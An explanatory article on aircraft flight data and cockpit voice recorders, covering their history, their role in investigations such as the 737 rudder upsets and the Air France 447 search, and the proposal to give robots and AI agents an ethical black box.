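# Flight data recorders and the proposed ethical black box for robots and AI

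## What flight recorders do and how investigators use them

A flight recorder is a crash-protected device that stores data or sound from an aircraft so that investigators can work out what happened in an accident and why. Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada airliner descended to about 60 feet over a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. The recorder overwrote the cockpit audio before anyone thought to save it. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency for transport accidents, could reconstruct the aircraft's path almost to the second, but they had no direct evidence of the crew's decisions.

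In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry a device like a flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. Since 2024 others have applied the idea to AI agents. Both proposals draw on aviation's example, and how far it applies depends on what aircraft recorders hold, what they miss and what investigators have to add from other sources.

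### The two recorders

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets civil aviation standards, requires large commercial aircraft to carry two recorders, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020). The flight data recorder (FDR) stores measurements of the aircraft's motion, controls and systems. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores speech, radio traffic and other sounds in the cockpit. Some newer units do both jobs. All flight recorders are orange, which makes them easier to find in wreckage.

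An FDR stores quantities called parameters, such as airspeed and rudder position. It typically records each one a few times a second, using values from sensors and systems already on the aircraft. US rules require newly manufactured aircraft to record at least 88 parameters, and some recorders can store more than 1,000 others, from flap position to smoke alarms, according to the NTSB's undated explainer *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. The Air Canada jet, which dated from 1992, had to record only 34.

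The CVR's main microphone usually sits on the overhead panel between the two pilots. It picks up conversation, engine noise, stall warnings, the sound of the landing gear, and other clicks and pops. From these sounds, investigators can often work out engine speed, system failures and the time of an event. Some of this information may be missing from the FDR.

Several properties of flight recorders come up whenever someone proposes a recorder for another kind of machine. The first is that they record continuously. A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) runs from the time the aircraft powers up until it powers down (US Federal Aviation Administration, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*, 2026), so nobody has to judge in advance whether a flight will be worth recording.

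Both devices have a fixed amount of memory and replace the oldest data with the newest. An FDR keeps at least the last 25 hours. A CVR long had to keep only the last two, but the FAA has since raised that minimum for newly built aircraft. Overwriting does little harm in a crash that cuts the electrical power, because the recorder stops and the last two hours stay in memory. After a near miss, however, the aircraft may land safely and keep flying, and the recorder can then erase the incident. At San Francisco the pilots were slow to tell their superiors, and by then, CBS News reported, the aircraft had made another flight.

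Recordings also need time stamps or another way to place them on a common clock. The FDR records time as one of its parameters. For the CVR, investigators take the local time from the time codes on air traffic control tapes and apply it to the transcript of the cockpit audio.

Flight recorders are built to survive crashes. SKYbrary's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)* describes recent designs that store the data on stacked memory boards inside a crash-survivable memory unit. The recorder is usually in the tail, where it is most likely to survive. According to the NTSB, it can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds, a fire of 1,100°C for 30 minutes, and water pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. A beacon emits an acoustic signal for 30 days after it touches water.

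Data flow only from the aircraft to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not disturb the flight. Pilots can stop the recorder by cutting its power. The FAA notes that crews sometimes do this right after landing to save the audio.

### What a safety investigation asks

A safety investigation examines an accident or incident to prevent another. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) organises it around three questions: what happened, why it happened and what that reveals about weaknesses in the system's design and operation, and how people can change the system so that it does not happen again.

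At San Francisco, the crew had clearance to land on runway 28R but lined up with the taxiway beside it. The parallel runway, 28L, was closed and dark that night, and the pilots, who were used to seeing both runways lit, mistook 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R. A notice about the closure was in their paperwork, among many other items. They were tired, and the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours. They also had not tuned the radio guidance that would have shown the error. This was the only approach in Air Canada's A320 database that required pilots to tune it by hand. The NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight* (2018) called for, among other things, cockpit alerts for aircraft that line up with something other than a runway, a better presentation of notices to pilots, and more conspicuous markers on closed runways.

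Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, but the event could have caused harm, which makes it a near miss. Much of routine safety investigation deals with near misses. Winfield and colleagues point out that individual airlines and hospitals conduct hundreds or thousands of internal investigations a year, many of them into near misses, and that most take days or weeks, compared with months or years for a national inquiry.

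Investigators keep this work apart from the assignment of blame. One reason is practical. Much of the evidence comes from people who made mistakes, and they will say less if their words can cost them their licence or a lawsuit. Safety departments in airlines therefore generally keep what they collect away from line managers and disciplinary proceedings. The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. (How far such protection extends to the recordings themselves is a separate legal dispute.)

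The other reason is that investigators looking for fault can stop once they have found the person who erred, while safety investigators must also explain why the error was easy to make and why nothing caught it. Winfield and colleagues describe the "Swiss Cheese" model, which many investigators use. In this model, safety depends on several layers of defence, such as alarms, training, management decisions and regulation. Every layer has holes, and an accident occurs when the holes line up. Examples of holes include a pilot forgetting to enter a radio frequency and a procedure that requires the entry on a single approach.

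### Putting recordings together with other evidence

Flight recordings rarely settle a case alone. At San Francisco the NTSB had the FDR, the recorded tower radio, radar, a security video, and the accounts of the pilots, the controller and the crews on the ground. On a common clock, the last minutes look like this:

| Time | Event | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 23:53:28 | Autopilot off, at 1,300 feet | FDR |
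| 23:55:45 | Crew asks the tower about lights on the runway, at 300 feet | Tower radio |
| 23:55:52 | Controller confirms that runway 28R is clear | Tower radio |
| 23:55:59 | Captain of a waiting airliner asks "where is that guy going?" | Tower radio |
| 23:56:05 | Throttles move forward, at about 89 feet | FDR |
| 23:56:07 | Lowest point, about 60 feet | FDR, corrected by the NTSB |
| 23:56:09 | Controller orders the aircraft to go around | Tower radio |

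Investigators needed both recordings to establish that the crew had begun to climb away before the controller told them to.

The NTSB also used the data to check the captain's memory. He recalled starting the climb at about 400 feet, but the NTSB put it at 89 feet based on the throttle levers, engine fan speed and his sidestick. His account of the runway closure also changed. A week after the event, he said he had seen the notice. A month after the event, he said that he and the first officer had discussed the closure before departure but had given it little weight because the flight was due to land before the runway closed. The NTSB observed that the flight was originally scheduled to land three minutes after the closure.

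The FDR showed that nobody had entered the radio frequency, but not why. The first officer could say only that he "must have missed" it. The NTSB concluded that without the cockpit audio it could not determine whether distraction, workload or something else caused this and other lapses. The audio would have shown what the pilots said on the final approach and when they said it, but it might not have explained the lapses, since a pilot can miss a step without making a sound.

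The FAA seems to overstate the case when it calls the two recorders "the only means available" to account for the aircraft movements and crew actions relevant to finding a cause. At San Francisco, investigators also learned a lot from the tower radio and the witnesses.

A later accident shows that investigators also have to check the recordings themselves. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's recorders came out of the river intact. The helicopter's combined recorder held about 13 hours of flight data and two hours of audio, but no position or time of day, because it was not designed to record either. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how investigators found the moment of impact in the helicopter's rotor speed and acceleration data and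 matched it to the impact on the jet's recorder.

One of the helicopter's parameters also had the wrong label. The recorder listed it as barometric altitude, which takes account of the local air pressure, but the wiring diagrams showed that it was pressure altitude, which does not. Even after the NTSB had applied the correction, the figure lay about 100 feet below the other altitude readings. Investigators had several ways to tell which was wrong:

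- The same parameter put the helicopter 80 to 100 feet below the known elevation of the places where it had taken off and landed.
- At impact the radio altimeters of the two aircraft, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the surface, agreed to within 10 feet.
- The wreckage fitted that reading, with a piece of the helicopter's tail rotor embedded in the lower rear fuselage of the jet.

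The collision happened at 278 feet. To find out why the barometric figure was low, pilots wearing chest cameras flew three helicopters of the same type and filmed the altimeters, which all read low. Air pushed down by the rotor accounts for part of the error, and the combined errors could arise in an altimeter working within its specifications. An investigator who relied on the recorded altitude alone would have placed the helicopter at the wrong height and missed an error that could mislead other crews.

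The NTSB then combined the recorder data with radar, the jet's broadcast position signals, and laser scans of similar cockpits to estimate what each pilot could have seen. For most of the last three minutes, the helicopter would have appeared less than one degree across in the jet's windscreen. These estimates indicate what was visible but don't establish whether a pilot noticed it.

The main findings in the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concern failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. Investigators learned about these failures from route charts, staffing records, safety reports and interviews rather than from flight recorders. The inquiry led to 50 recommendations.

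### Two meanings of "black box"

The nickname "black box" is older than the flight recorder. Pascoe, in *Black Box*, traces it to the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command in the Second World War, where it referred to the equipment that guided night raids to their targets. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, later used it for any system that an observer can know only by its inputs and outputs. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses the term in two senses in his work on secret algorithms. A black box can be a recording device of the kind found in planes, trains and cars, or a system "whose workings are mysterious", as Rubel quotes him in a review of *The Black Box Society*.

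The two meanings of "black box" are almost opposite, and they are easily confused in discussions of AI. A flight recorder helps explain an event. A large neural network is a black box in Wiener's sense, and a recorder attached to it can preserve its inputs and outputs, and perhaps some of the steps between, but the reasons for a given output stay as obscure as before.

### Robots and AI agents

A robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts. Sensors such as cameras and microphones take in its surroundings, software uses their signals to choose an action, and actuators (motors, grippers, loudspeakers) carry it out. The cycle repeats, often many times a second.

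Winfield and colleagues give an invented example of an elderly woman who lives at home with an assistance robot, whose functions include calling for help if she falls or stops moving. A neighbour finds her on the floor and the robot wandering aimlessly, having called nobody. The robot's sensors may have missed the fall, its software may have classified her as resting, or the call may have failed. These failures look the same to the neighbour, but each needs a different repair. A recording of the robot's sensor inputs, decisions and actions could show which one occurred. Without a recording, the family depends on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which may have no way of finding out either.

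An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools. The model is a neural network whose weights, often billions of numbers set by training, determine how it turns an input into an output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

A language model only produces tokens. To do anything with them, it needs a harness, the software that gives the model its input, carries out its tool calls and can log the input and the calls. A tool call is a request to run a particular program, such as one that searches the web, opens a file or sends an email. The model writes the request in a format the harness recognises, and the harness runs the program and adds the result to the model's next input. Tool results largely play the role of a robot's sensors, and tool calls play the role of its actuators.

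The nearest thing an agent has to a flight recording is its trace, the time-ordered log of its model calls, tool calls and results. If an agent is asked to tidy a folder and deletes a file that mattered, a full trace would hold the original instruction, the list of files the agent received, the command that deleted the file and what that command returned. It may also hold the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers or acts. A harness can store that text like any other output if the model's supplier makes it available, but the text is something the model wrote, not a readout of the computation inside the network.

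## From film and foil to 88 recorded parameters, 1939–1997

The first flight recorders stored very little, because each quantity needed its own instrument and its own line on a strip of film or metal. Engineers had to choose in advance which few to record. The list of parameters grew slowly, often after existing recorders held too little data to explain an accident. By contrast, the software that connects an AI agent to its tools can log almost everything that passes between them, because all of it is already digital.

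### The inventors

The French engineer François Hussenot and his colleague Paul Beaudouin built one of the earliest working recorders in 1939, at the Marignane flight test centre. A small mirror tilted in proportion to a quantity such as speed or altitude and reflected a thin ray of light onto a moving strip of photographic film, 8 metres long and 88 millimetres wide, where the light drew a curve. Engineers could read the developed film without a playback machine, but they couldn't reuse it, so the recorder suited test flights better than daily airline service. It did not record sound. French test centres kept using the type into the 1970s.

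During the Second World War, Len Harrison and Vic Husband, working at Farnborough in England, recorded flight data on copper foil instead of film. Each instrument or control moved a stylus that pressed a mark into the foil, which advanced at set intervals. They intended the unit to preserve its data through a crash and a fire. In the United States, James Ryan, an engineering professor at the University of Minnesota, applied for a patent on a flight recorder in August 1953. He received it in 1960, after the first US recorder rule had taken effect.

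David Warren, a fuel scientist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, added voice recording. His father had died in an airliner crash over Bass Strait in 1934. Warren was helping to investigate the crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, and had recently seen a miniature voice recorder at a trade show. He reasoned that if a passenger had carried one and investigators had found it in the wreckage, they could have played it back. Warren set out the idea in a report in 1954, built a prototype in 1956 and had a combined voice and data recorder by 1958.

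His device stored speech and instrument readings magnetically on a single wire. New recordings could overwrite old ones, as they still do in today's recorders, so the device could run on every flight without anyone changing film.

In Australia, the civil aviation department found little immediate use for the device, the air force expected it to record more swearing than explanation, and the pilots' federation objected to pilots being listened to. Sir Robert Hardingham, secretary of the British Air Registration Board, took an interest when he saw the prototype on a visit in 1958, and he arranged for Warren to demonstrate it in the United Kingdom. Three engineers then joined Warren to develop an airborne version with a fire-resistant, shockproof case, and a British firm manufactured it as the "Red Egg".

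Edmund Boniface, an engineer at Lockheed, independently designed a cockpit sound recorder. He had helped investigate two Lockheed Electra airliners that each lost a wing in cruise, and he wondered what the pilots had said and heard before the wings came off. His design kept at least the last 30 minutes of sound on a loop. When he filed for a patent again in 1963, he added a switch that let the pilot erase the tape after a safe landing.

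### The first mandates

In 1958 the United States made data recorders compulsory for large airliners that flew above 25,000 feet. The recorders had to log airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration against time. An investigator could use these to work out the aircraft's path and how hard it had been shaken, but could learn almost nothing about what the pilots or the control surfaces were doing.

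On 10 June 1960 a Fokker Friendship of Trans Australia Airlines crashed into the sea near Mackay in Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The inquiry could not establish the cause, and it recommended recorders. Australia, where Warren had found little support, became the first country to require cockpit voice recording.

Britain required data recorders in new turbine-engined transports in 1965 and brought in large piston-engined aircraft the next year. By 1967 US airliners had to carry a voice recorder as well, with 30 minutes of sound. That was one pass of a typical tape loop, and it often proved too short, because the conversation that mattered had taken place earlier. (Regulators have since raised the figure to two hours and, for new aircraft, to 25.)

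Small airlines stayed outside these rules for much longer. The FAA (1988) acknowledged that US regulations for commuter airlines had not required recorders until that year, and that investigators had lacked vital data on commuter accidents as a result.

### Storage media and survival tests

A foil recorder scratches its traces into a slowly moving metal strip. Investigators measure the height of each scratch under a microscope and convert it into knots or feet. The strip resists heat well, but every parameter needs its own stylus and track, so the recorder can store only a few parameters.

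Magnetic tape removed that limit. A digital recorder samples its sensors in turn and writes each reading as a number, so a single tape can hold dozens of parameters. But a tape mechanism has moving parts that need regular maintenance, and investigators often struggle to recover sound from a tape after water has entered the housing. Solid-state memory, which became practical for recorders around 1990, stores the data on chips and has no moving parts.

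USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, carried a voice recorder that used tape and a data recorder that used flash memory. According to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, USAir Flight 427, Boeing 737-300, N513AU* (1999), the voice recorder was damaged, but its tape yielded 30 minutes and 56 seconds of excellent sound. The impact also damaged the data recorder's casing and electronics, but the protected memory module inside was intact. That module is the only part of the recorder that has to survive a crash, and survival tests cover little else.

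| Hazard | What the protected memory must withstand |
|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Piercing | A 500-pound weight dropped from 10 feet onto a quarter-inch steel pin |
| Crushing | 5,000 pounds for five minutes along each axis |
| Intense fire | A flame of 1,100°C |
| Long, cooler fire | 260°C for ten hours |
| Deep water | The pressure at 20,000 feet |

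The long fire test reflects conditions at real crash sites such as Pittsburgh, where the wreckage burned for about five hours and smouldered for several days.

By then the main constraint was getting data to the recorder rather than storing it. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter to the FAA, explains that many recorders in older aircraft had unused capacity. In those aircraft each sensor had its own wire to the recorder, sometimes running the length of the fuselage, and adding one parameter cost about $1,000. Newer aircraft had a data bus, a shared line that already carried readings from many sensors to the cockpit displays and computers, and a recorder could collect data from that line.

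### Three Boeing 737 upsets

The rudder is the hinged panel at the back of an aircraft's tail fin. It swings the nose left or right, a movement called yaw. Yaw makes the aircraft roll, because the wing on the outside of the swing moves faster and produces more lift. At low speeds, a 737 with its rudder turned fully to one side will keep rolling even if the pilot turns the control wheel fully the other way.

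Between 1991 and 1996, three 737s yawed and rolled for no obvious reason. None of their recorders stored the position of the rudder or the pedals that control it.

| Flight | Outcome | Parameters recorded | Roll and pitch recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United 585, Colorado Springs, 3 March 1991 | All 25 on board killed | 5 | No |
| USAir 427, near Pittsburgh, 8 September 1994 | All 132 on board killed | 13 | Yes |
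| Eastwind 517, near Richmond, 9 June 1996 | Crew recovered, nobody hurt | 11 | Yes |

(Many accounts give USAir 427 eleven parameters, which is what the rules were about to require. Its recorder also stored exhaust temperature and fuel flow.)

United 585 was turning towards the runway at about 1,000 feet when it swung right and dived, and it hit the ground about ten seconds later. The recorder held altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the times when the crew pressed the radio switch. Pilots had reported unexplained rudder movements on the same aircraft twice in the week before. Strong winds were also blowing off the mountains that morning, and they can form a rotor, a horizontal whirl of air that can roll an aircraft over. The NTSB closed the case in 1992, unable to choose between the two explanations it considered most likely, a control fault and a rotor.

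Measurements later weakened the rotor theory. Simulations had shown that a rotor would need to turn at about 0.6 radians per second to cause extreme control difficulties in a 737. In 1997 weather researchers measured the rotors around Colorado Springs and found none faster than 0.05 radians per second. The winds on the day of the accident were two to three times stronger than during the measurements, which might raise the figure to 0.15, a quarter of the rate required. By 1999 the NTSB considered a rotor very unlikely.

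### Inferring the rudder's movement

USAir 427 was at 6,000 feet in clear, calm weather when it flew into the wake of a Boeing 727 about four nautical miles ahead. It rolled left, steadied briefly, rolled further left and stalled. It hit the ground about 26 seconds after the first disturbance. A bent rod in the rudder's actuator suggested that the rudder was about 2° to the right at impact, but the wreckage didn't show its position when the crew lost control. Investigators had to infer that from the aircraft's motion.

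Boeing started with a method from its flight testing, called kinematic analysis, which works backwards from motion to controls. Its engineers drew a smooth curve through the recorded headings and did the same for roll and pitch. The slope of the heading curve gives the rate at which the nose was turning, and the slope of that rate gives the yaw acceleration. By Newton's laws, the acceleration multiplied by the aircraft's moment of inertia (its resistance to turning) equals the total turning force. An aerodynamic model of the 737 then estimates how much of that force came from everything other than the rudder. Put very simply:

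rudder's share = (moment of inertia × yaw acceleration) − (shares of the wake, sideslip, damping and other controls)

The model also gives the rudder angle that would produce the remaining force.

The recorder stored heading only once a second. A simple estimate of the acceleration adds the headings one second before and one second after a reading, then subtracts twice the reading itself. An error of half a degree in the middle reading therefore shifts the estimate by a full degree per second squared. Smoothing reduces such errors, but engineers can draw many different curves through the same points, and each gives a different rudder history. Boeing warned that with fewer than two headings a second, the calculated rudder position shows oscillations that are just noise.

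The NTSB's investigators therefore assumed a sequence of control movements, fed it into a computer simulation of the 737 and compared the resulting flight with the recorded one. They changed the assumptions and reran the simulation until heading, roll, pitch and vertical acceleration all matched well. They worked out the position of the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down) from the recorded position of the control column, and engine thrust from the recorded fan speed. Their first guesses for the rudder and control wheel came from the kinematic work.

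Investigators also had to work out how much of the aircraft's motion the wake had caused. In autumn 1995 test pilots flew a 737 through the wake of a 727 about 150 times, with smoke generators on the 727's wingtips to make the wake visible. The encounters jolted the 737, usually for a few seconds, but never caused a loss of control. The flight data from USAir 427 show the nose continuing to swing left after 1903:00, about three seconds after the aircraft met the wake, and the NTSB concluded that the wake alone would not have caused this.

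In the best-fitting simulation, the wake pushes the nose left just after 1902:58. About a second later the rudder swings left to roughly 12.5°, the furthest the hydraulics could hold it against the airflow, and stays there until the aircraft stalls at about 1903:08.

This match is good evidence, though less independent than it looks. The original wake model implied that the first officer had turned the control wheel all the way when the aircraft was banked only 15°. The NTSB thought this reaction implausible and altered the model to fit a wheel angle of 60°. It also lengthened two of the wake's encounters with the tail fin, by 0.10 and about 0.35 seconds, to bring the simulated heading closer to the recorded one. Each adjustment is reasonable, but a close fit proves less about the rudder the more freely investigators can adjust the wake.

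The parties disagreed about what had moved the rudder, but US Airways' submission to the inquiry, *USAir 427*, observes that all of them seemed to agree it had gone fully left.

### A valve or a foot

An aircraft responds to the angle of its rudder in the same way whatever moved the rudder, so the motion data could support two different explanations. In Boeing's account, the first officer pressed the left pedal, eased off, pressed it again a second later and held it down until impact. In the NTSB's account, he correctly pressed the right pedal, but the rudder moved left.

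The second explanation requires a fault in the hydraulic valve that directs fluid to the rudder's actuator. The valve has two slides, one inside the other, and its designers intended the inner slide to cancel the effect if the outer one jammed. In October 1996 investigators chilled the valve unit from USAir 427 to about −40°C and injected hydraulic fluid at about 77°C, and the outer slide briefly stuck. Investigators had known since 1992 that some of these valves could reverse the rudder if the two slides jammed together. Boeing's engineers studied the new results and found another way the rudder could reverse. If the outer slide jams away from its neutral position and the pilot then presses the pedal fast, the linkage inside the unit bends and the inner slide travels too far, so the fluid flows the wrong way and moves the rudder opposite to the command.

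The accident unit was also easier to reverse than a new one. When investigators jammed the outer slides with a tool, the accident unit stalled or reversed with the slide 12 per cent of the way from neutral in one direction, compared with 38 per cent for a new unit. In the other direction, the figures were 41 per cent for the accident unit and 54 per cent for the new one.

None of this shows that the valve jammed over Pittsburgh. The temperature shock in the test was far greater than normal flight would produce, and the same unit worked properly in a milder test that simulated a hydraulic failure. The jams in the laboratory left no marks on the metal, so the clean surfaces inside the valve were not evidence for or against a jam. The NTSB settled on a reversal as the most likely cause partly because, based on the cockpit audio and studies of human performance, it did not believe that a pilot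 would hold full left rudder for more than 20 seconds while the aircraft rolled left into the ground.

A recording of the pedal positions alone might not have shown whether the pilot or a jam moved the rudder. In June 1997 Boeing fitted a parked 737 with a tool that imitated the jam, and investigators took turns in the pilot's seat. When they pushed hard on the left pedal, it rose against the foot until it reached its upper stop, and pushing harder did not stop it. Because the 737's pedals follow its rudder, both can end up in the same positions whether a pilot is deliberately holding the left pedal down or losing a struggle to push the right one. The force on the pedals would distinguish the two cases, but the simulations could not recover it. The NTSB's best match to the recorded flight assumed that the pilot pressed with 400 pounds, falling to 200, but the agency could also match the flight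 with about 70.

### The pilots who survived

Unlike the crews in the two crashes, the crew of Eastwind 517 could describe what happened. The captain was descending towards Richmond at night, with his feet resting on the pedals, when the aircraft yawed and rolled to the right. He said he "stood pretty hard on the pedal" on the left side, and that it felt stiff and did not respond normally. He turned the wheel left and added power on the right engine. The crew then switched off the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections, and after several seconds the aircraft flew normally again.

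The NTSB concluded that the rudder had reversed, moving right when the captain commanded left. His testimony made this the most direct of the three cases, but parts of it conflicted with other evidence. He first thought that the aircraft had held a bank of 25 to 30°, but the recorder showed 10 to 15°. He and the first officer estimated his wheel movement at 40 to 45°, while the kinematic studies put it nearer 60°. The voice recorder kept running after the upset and erased the relevant sound from its 30-minute tape.

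The yaw damper was another possible cause. Mechanics had set it up so that it could push the rudder 4.5° to the right instead of the usual 3°, and investigators found worn wiring that could have triggered a full command. A recorded rudder angle would have shown at once whether the rudder moved further than the damper could push it.

The NTSB then reexamined United 585 in light of the valve tests and the Eastwind case. Eight years after that crash, it concluded that a reversal was again the most likely cause.

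Other investigations in the same period went much faster than the USAir 427 inquiry, which took four and a half years. On 31 October 1994, less than eight weeks after the Pittsburgh crash, an ATR-72 turboprop rolled over and dived into a field at Roselawn, Indiana, killing 68 people. Its recorder held 98 parameters. Within hours of receiving it, the NTSB could see that the autopilot had disconnected as the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air reached 5 degrees, and that within a quarter of a second the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll, had moved almost as far as they could. The agency issued urgent recommendations within days. It still had to find out why the ailerons had moved, but it already knew which part of the aircraft to investigate.

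### The 1997 rule and what it left out

The technology of the time could record rudder position. When three Air France 737s had rudder anomalies in 1993, French investigators had about 206 parameters to study, including the positions of the control surfaces. The data came from quick access recorders, which airlines install for maintenance and which have no crash protection.

US rules did not require recorders to track the position of control surfaces. According to the NTSB's 1995 letter, the list of required parameters had been determined by the agency's accident experience and the capacity of the devices. For decades, most of the accidents it investigated involved wind shear, runway overruns, or sound aircraft flown into the ground by crews who had lost track of their position. To explain those accidents, investigators need speed, height and acceleration. Few accidents had involved a control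 surface moving by itself, so few people had thought to record control surface positions.

Where the rules covered controls, they let an airline record either the pilot's input or the control surface's position, provided that one could be worked out from the other. This required one fewer sensor, but it was reliable only if the connection between pilot and surface was working, which was in doubt on the 737.

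The number of parameters an aircraft had to record depended on when the FAA had approved its design and when it was built. The 737's design dated from the 1960s, so even fairly new 737s fell under the weakest rule, and 79 per cent of the 737s on the US register had to record only five parameters.

| Aircraft | Parameters required |
|---|---|
| Design approved before October 1969, built before 26 May 1989 | 5, rising to 11 by May 1995 |
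| Design approved after October 1969, or built after 26 May 1989 | 17 |
| Built after 11 October 1991 | 31 |
| Built after 19 August 2002 (1997 rule) | 88 |

In the letter, the NTSB urged the FAA to have every airline 737 recording pilot inputs and control surface positions by the end of 1995. It estimated the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 for each of up to 1,000 aircraft. For a broader upgrade of older airliners, it calculated that even the highest estimate, $70,000 per aircraft, would come to less than seven cents a passenger when spread over ten years. The FAA accepted the aim but called the deadline "an extremely aggressive schedule". Eastwind 517 went out of control almost six months after that deadline.

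The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), published on 17 July, lists 88 parameters, including the control inputs and surface positions missing from the recordings of all three 737s. The number an aircraft must record depends on its age. According to the FAA's *Air carrier certification and operations*, only aircraft built after 19 August 2002 must record all 88. Airlines could wait to upgrade existing aircraft until the first heavy maintenance check after 18 August 1999, and some waited as long as they could. When another 737 had an upset in February 1999, the NTSB learned that its owner planned to install the new recording equipment in March 2001, although the aircraft was due for heavy maintenance the month after the upset.

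Like earlier lists, the new one did not require all the data that investigators later found they needed. When the NTSB sent its 1995 request, no one knew that a jam of the outer slide alone could reverse the rudder, and for existing 737s the agency asked for the positions of the controls but not the forces on them. By 1999 it knew that pedal force could be the decisive measurement. The 1997 rule required control forces only on the newest aircraft and did not cover the yaw damper's commands, so the NTSB asked for both on every airline 737. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) added parameters for the 737 seventeen years after the crash at Colorado Springs and applied them to aircraft built after 18 August 2000.

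## Lost and overwritten recordings and the rules they changed, 2009–2026

After the 737 accidents, regulators required recorders to store more parameters. Since 2009, they have had to deal more often with recordings that investigators could not obtain. Some recorders lay on the sea floor, some had lost power before the crash, and some had recorded over the minutes investigators needed. Each failure has its own remedies, and in several cases the remedy existed years before an accident involving an airliner that lacked it.

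### Recorders on the sea floor

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. In its last minutes the aircraft automatically sent the airline 24 maintenance messages. These showed that its airspeed readings had become inconsistent, but not how the pilots responded. To find that out, investigators needed the flight recorders, which were about 3,900 metres underwater.

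Each recorder had an acoustic beacon with a 30-day battery. The signal carries a few kilometres at best, so ships had to tow hydrophones deep below the surface across the search area. This area was a circle with a radius of 40 nautical miles around the aircraft's last reported position. The ships listened until the batteries would have run out but heard nothing, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed.

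For the next attempt the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, had statisticians draw up a probability map. Each unsuccessful search made it less likely that the wreck lay in the area searched, by an amount that depended on how reliable the search was. If the beacons had been working, the silence around the last reported position was strong evidence that the wreck was elsewhere. If the crash had broken both beacons, the silence was very weak evidence, and the area near that position became the most promising again. In April 2011, about a week into the new search, underwater robots found the wreck there, roughly 6.5 nautical miles from the last reported position. A month later a remotely operated vehicle brought up the recorders, which were both still readable after 23 months under water.

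The recordings showed that the autopilot disconnected when the airspeed readings failed, and that the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It stayed stalled until it hit the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Nobody could have worked this out from the maintenance messages. But the flying pilot sat on the right, and the FDR stored airspeed from only the left-hand and standby instruments, so investigators had no direct record of the airspeed on his display.

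The BEA recommended beacons that last 90 days, and a second beacon on the airframe that transmits at a lower frequency, which carries farther through water. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted both for large aircraft, with a deadline of 2018, though it required the second beacon only on those making long flights over water. The lower frequency might have helped in 2009, but the longer battery probably wouldn't have, because ships had already listened in the right area while the original batteries should still have been working.

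Searchers for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 had no known position to start from. The Boeing 777 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board, disappeared from air traffic control screens, turned back across Malaysia and flew on for hours. The only evidence of its later path came from a satellite terminal on board, which answered roughly hourly checks from the network until 08:19. Engineers used the time each reply took to calculate the aircraft's distance from the satellite, which put it somewhere on a long arc. Small shifts in the signal's frequency made the southern part of the arc, in the Indian Ocean, more likely. Ships had searched 120,000 square kilometres of seabed by January 2017 without finding the wreck. Later searches have not found it either, and in 2018 Malaysian investigators concluded that they could not determine the cause.

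A 90-day beacon would have been of little use along an arc of that length. The airline had also let the battery on the FDR's beacon pass its expiry date in December 2012. The CVR kept only two hours of sound, and the aircraft flew for about seven hours after the turn, so even if searchers had found it, any conversation at the turn would have been overwritten long before the crash.

Regulators have therefore also tried to shrink the search area. Under ICAO's standards, airlines must track large aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes. At cruising speed, a jet covers about 120 nautical miles in that time. Newly built large airliners must also have a transmitter that switches on automatically when the aircraft is in distress and reports its position at least once a minute, which should put a crash site within about six nautical miles. Older aircraft don't need one. Recovery can still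 be slow. After K2 Airways 1732, a cargo 737, crashed in the Arabian Sea off Pakistan on 7 July 2026, searchers took 84 days to raise one of its recorders and had not found the other by November.

### Ejectable recorders and transmission in flight

An ejectable recorder leaves the aircraft as it crashes. The memory sits in a light, buoyant panel on the outside of the fuselage or tail, together with a radio locator beacon. When sensors detect water or a deforming airframe, a spring throws the panel clear, and it floats while the beacon signals to satellites. Navies and operators of offshore helicopters have used such units for decades. One on Malaysia Airlines 370 could have given rescuers a position on the first day, instead of an arc of possible positions. But the mechanism can also release the panel by mistake, over a city or into the tail, and airlines would have to maintain it on thousands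 of aircraft that never crash. The panel may also fail to separate in a crash, so aircraft usually keep a fixed recorder as well.

The other approach is to send the data to the ground before the crash. A common recorder format stores 1,024 words of 12 bits each second, or about 12 kilobits, so a ten-hour flight produces only about 55 megabytes. Cockpit sound needs more. To avoid paying for continuous transmission, airlines can have the aircraft start sending only when software detects trouble, such as an extreme bank angle or a stall warning. The aircraft then sends the preceding minutes from memory along with the live data.

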